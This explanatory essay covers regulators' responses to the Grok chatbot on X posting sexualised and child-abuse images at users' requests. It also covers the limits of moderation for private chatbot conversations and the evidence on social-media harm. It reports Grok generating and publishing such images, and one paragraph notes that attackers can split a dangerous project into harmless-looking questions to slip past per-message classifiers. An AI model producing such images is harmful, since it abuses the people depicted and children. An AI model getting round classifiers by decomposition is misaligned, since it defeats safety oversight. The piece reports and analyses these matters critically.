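Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network X. In late 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Campaigners also counted at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

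Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included it because it was part of X's service or a closely related system. One of the reports classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

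Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in early January 2026. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. Within three days, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Reuters reporters still got Grok to make some sexualised images in tests several weeks later.

On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X submitted the required report before launch, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

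Neither regulator had reached a decision by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The Commission's case was still open on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. Public pressure and the threat of penalties may have helped change Grok within weeks, but the investigations have not yet established what X did wrong.

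The British case also exposed a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers content that users share with one another, as well as search results and pornography. It generally doesn't cover other images or text that a chatbot creates in a private conversation without searching the internet. Ofcom (2026) therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, though it could investigate their spread on X.

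Lawmakers have since targeted the tools directly. A British ban on creating such images, or asking someone to create them, took effect on 6 February. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people began to apply in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. Enforcement would have been enough for X, but the new ban also covers small apps with far fewer than 45 million users, which are exempt from the DSA's duties to assess systemic risks.

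### Private conversations and dangerous skills

Grok was unusually easy to investigate because it posted its images on a public network. Researchers could collect them, and victims could find and report them. Most chatbot conversations are private, so no other user sees a dangerous answer, and there are no shares or sudden rises in views to alert the company. Appel's comparison lists this difference as one of 21 features, but much of the DSA depends on it because the law deals with how services spread and amplify content.

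Platforms can limit the damage from a published post by removing it or showing it to fewer people. But if a chatbot teaches someone to culture a dangerous microbe, deleting the conversation doesn't remove the knowledge. An attacker can also divide a project into questions that each look harmless, so a classifier that judges one message at a time may miss it. Looking at an account's behaviour over weeks works better, and platforms have long done this to track spam and foreign propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI published the first report by an AI company on deceptive campaigns that had used its models. However, such monitoring intrudes on privacy, and people can avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own computer.

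Content moderation is a good precedent for handling everyday abuse of a hosted model. It is much less useful for deciding whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities, because platforms have rarely had to consider what a user could do with a post after reading it.

### Whether regulators acted too late

Many people who want early AI rules argue that governments waited too long to regulate social media. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but the EU's Digital Services Act did not impose duties on the largest platforms until August 2023. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

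The argument also assumes that earlier rules would have prevented serious harm, and the evidence on young people is mixed. In one of the better studies, published in 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, even a shift this small would raise the share of students beyond a threshold for serious symptoms from 10% to about 11.6%. The study measured an early version of Facebook among college students, so it provides little direct evidence about today's video feeds or younger teenagers.

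In a randomised experiment in 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing among about 355,000 adolescents. Their data were correlational, and a few adolescents could be seriously harmed even if the average effect is small. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population, but found that some uses could harm some young people.

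These studies justify concern about vulnerable users and particular features. They don't show that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression, or that a law passed in 2010 would have prevented it. Lawmakers at the time would have had little idea what to require. Section 230 was an early rule, and many critics now blame it for the lack of later rules. Britain passed its Online Safety Act 11 months after ChatGPT appeared, but the Act left out most private conversations with chatbots.

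The delay in getting evidence is easier to criticise. Platforms could run experiments on millions of users, while outside researchers mostly relied on surveys. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The girls' own impressions did not prove causation, but the company had not published them. European law now lets researchers request such data from the largest platforms. Anyone studying whether chatbots harm teenagers still depends mainly on what AI developers choose to share.
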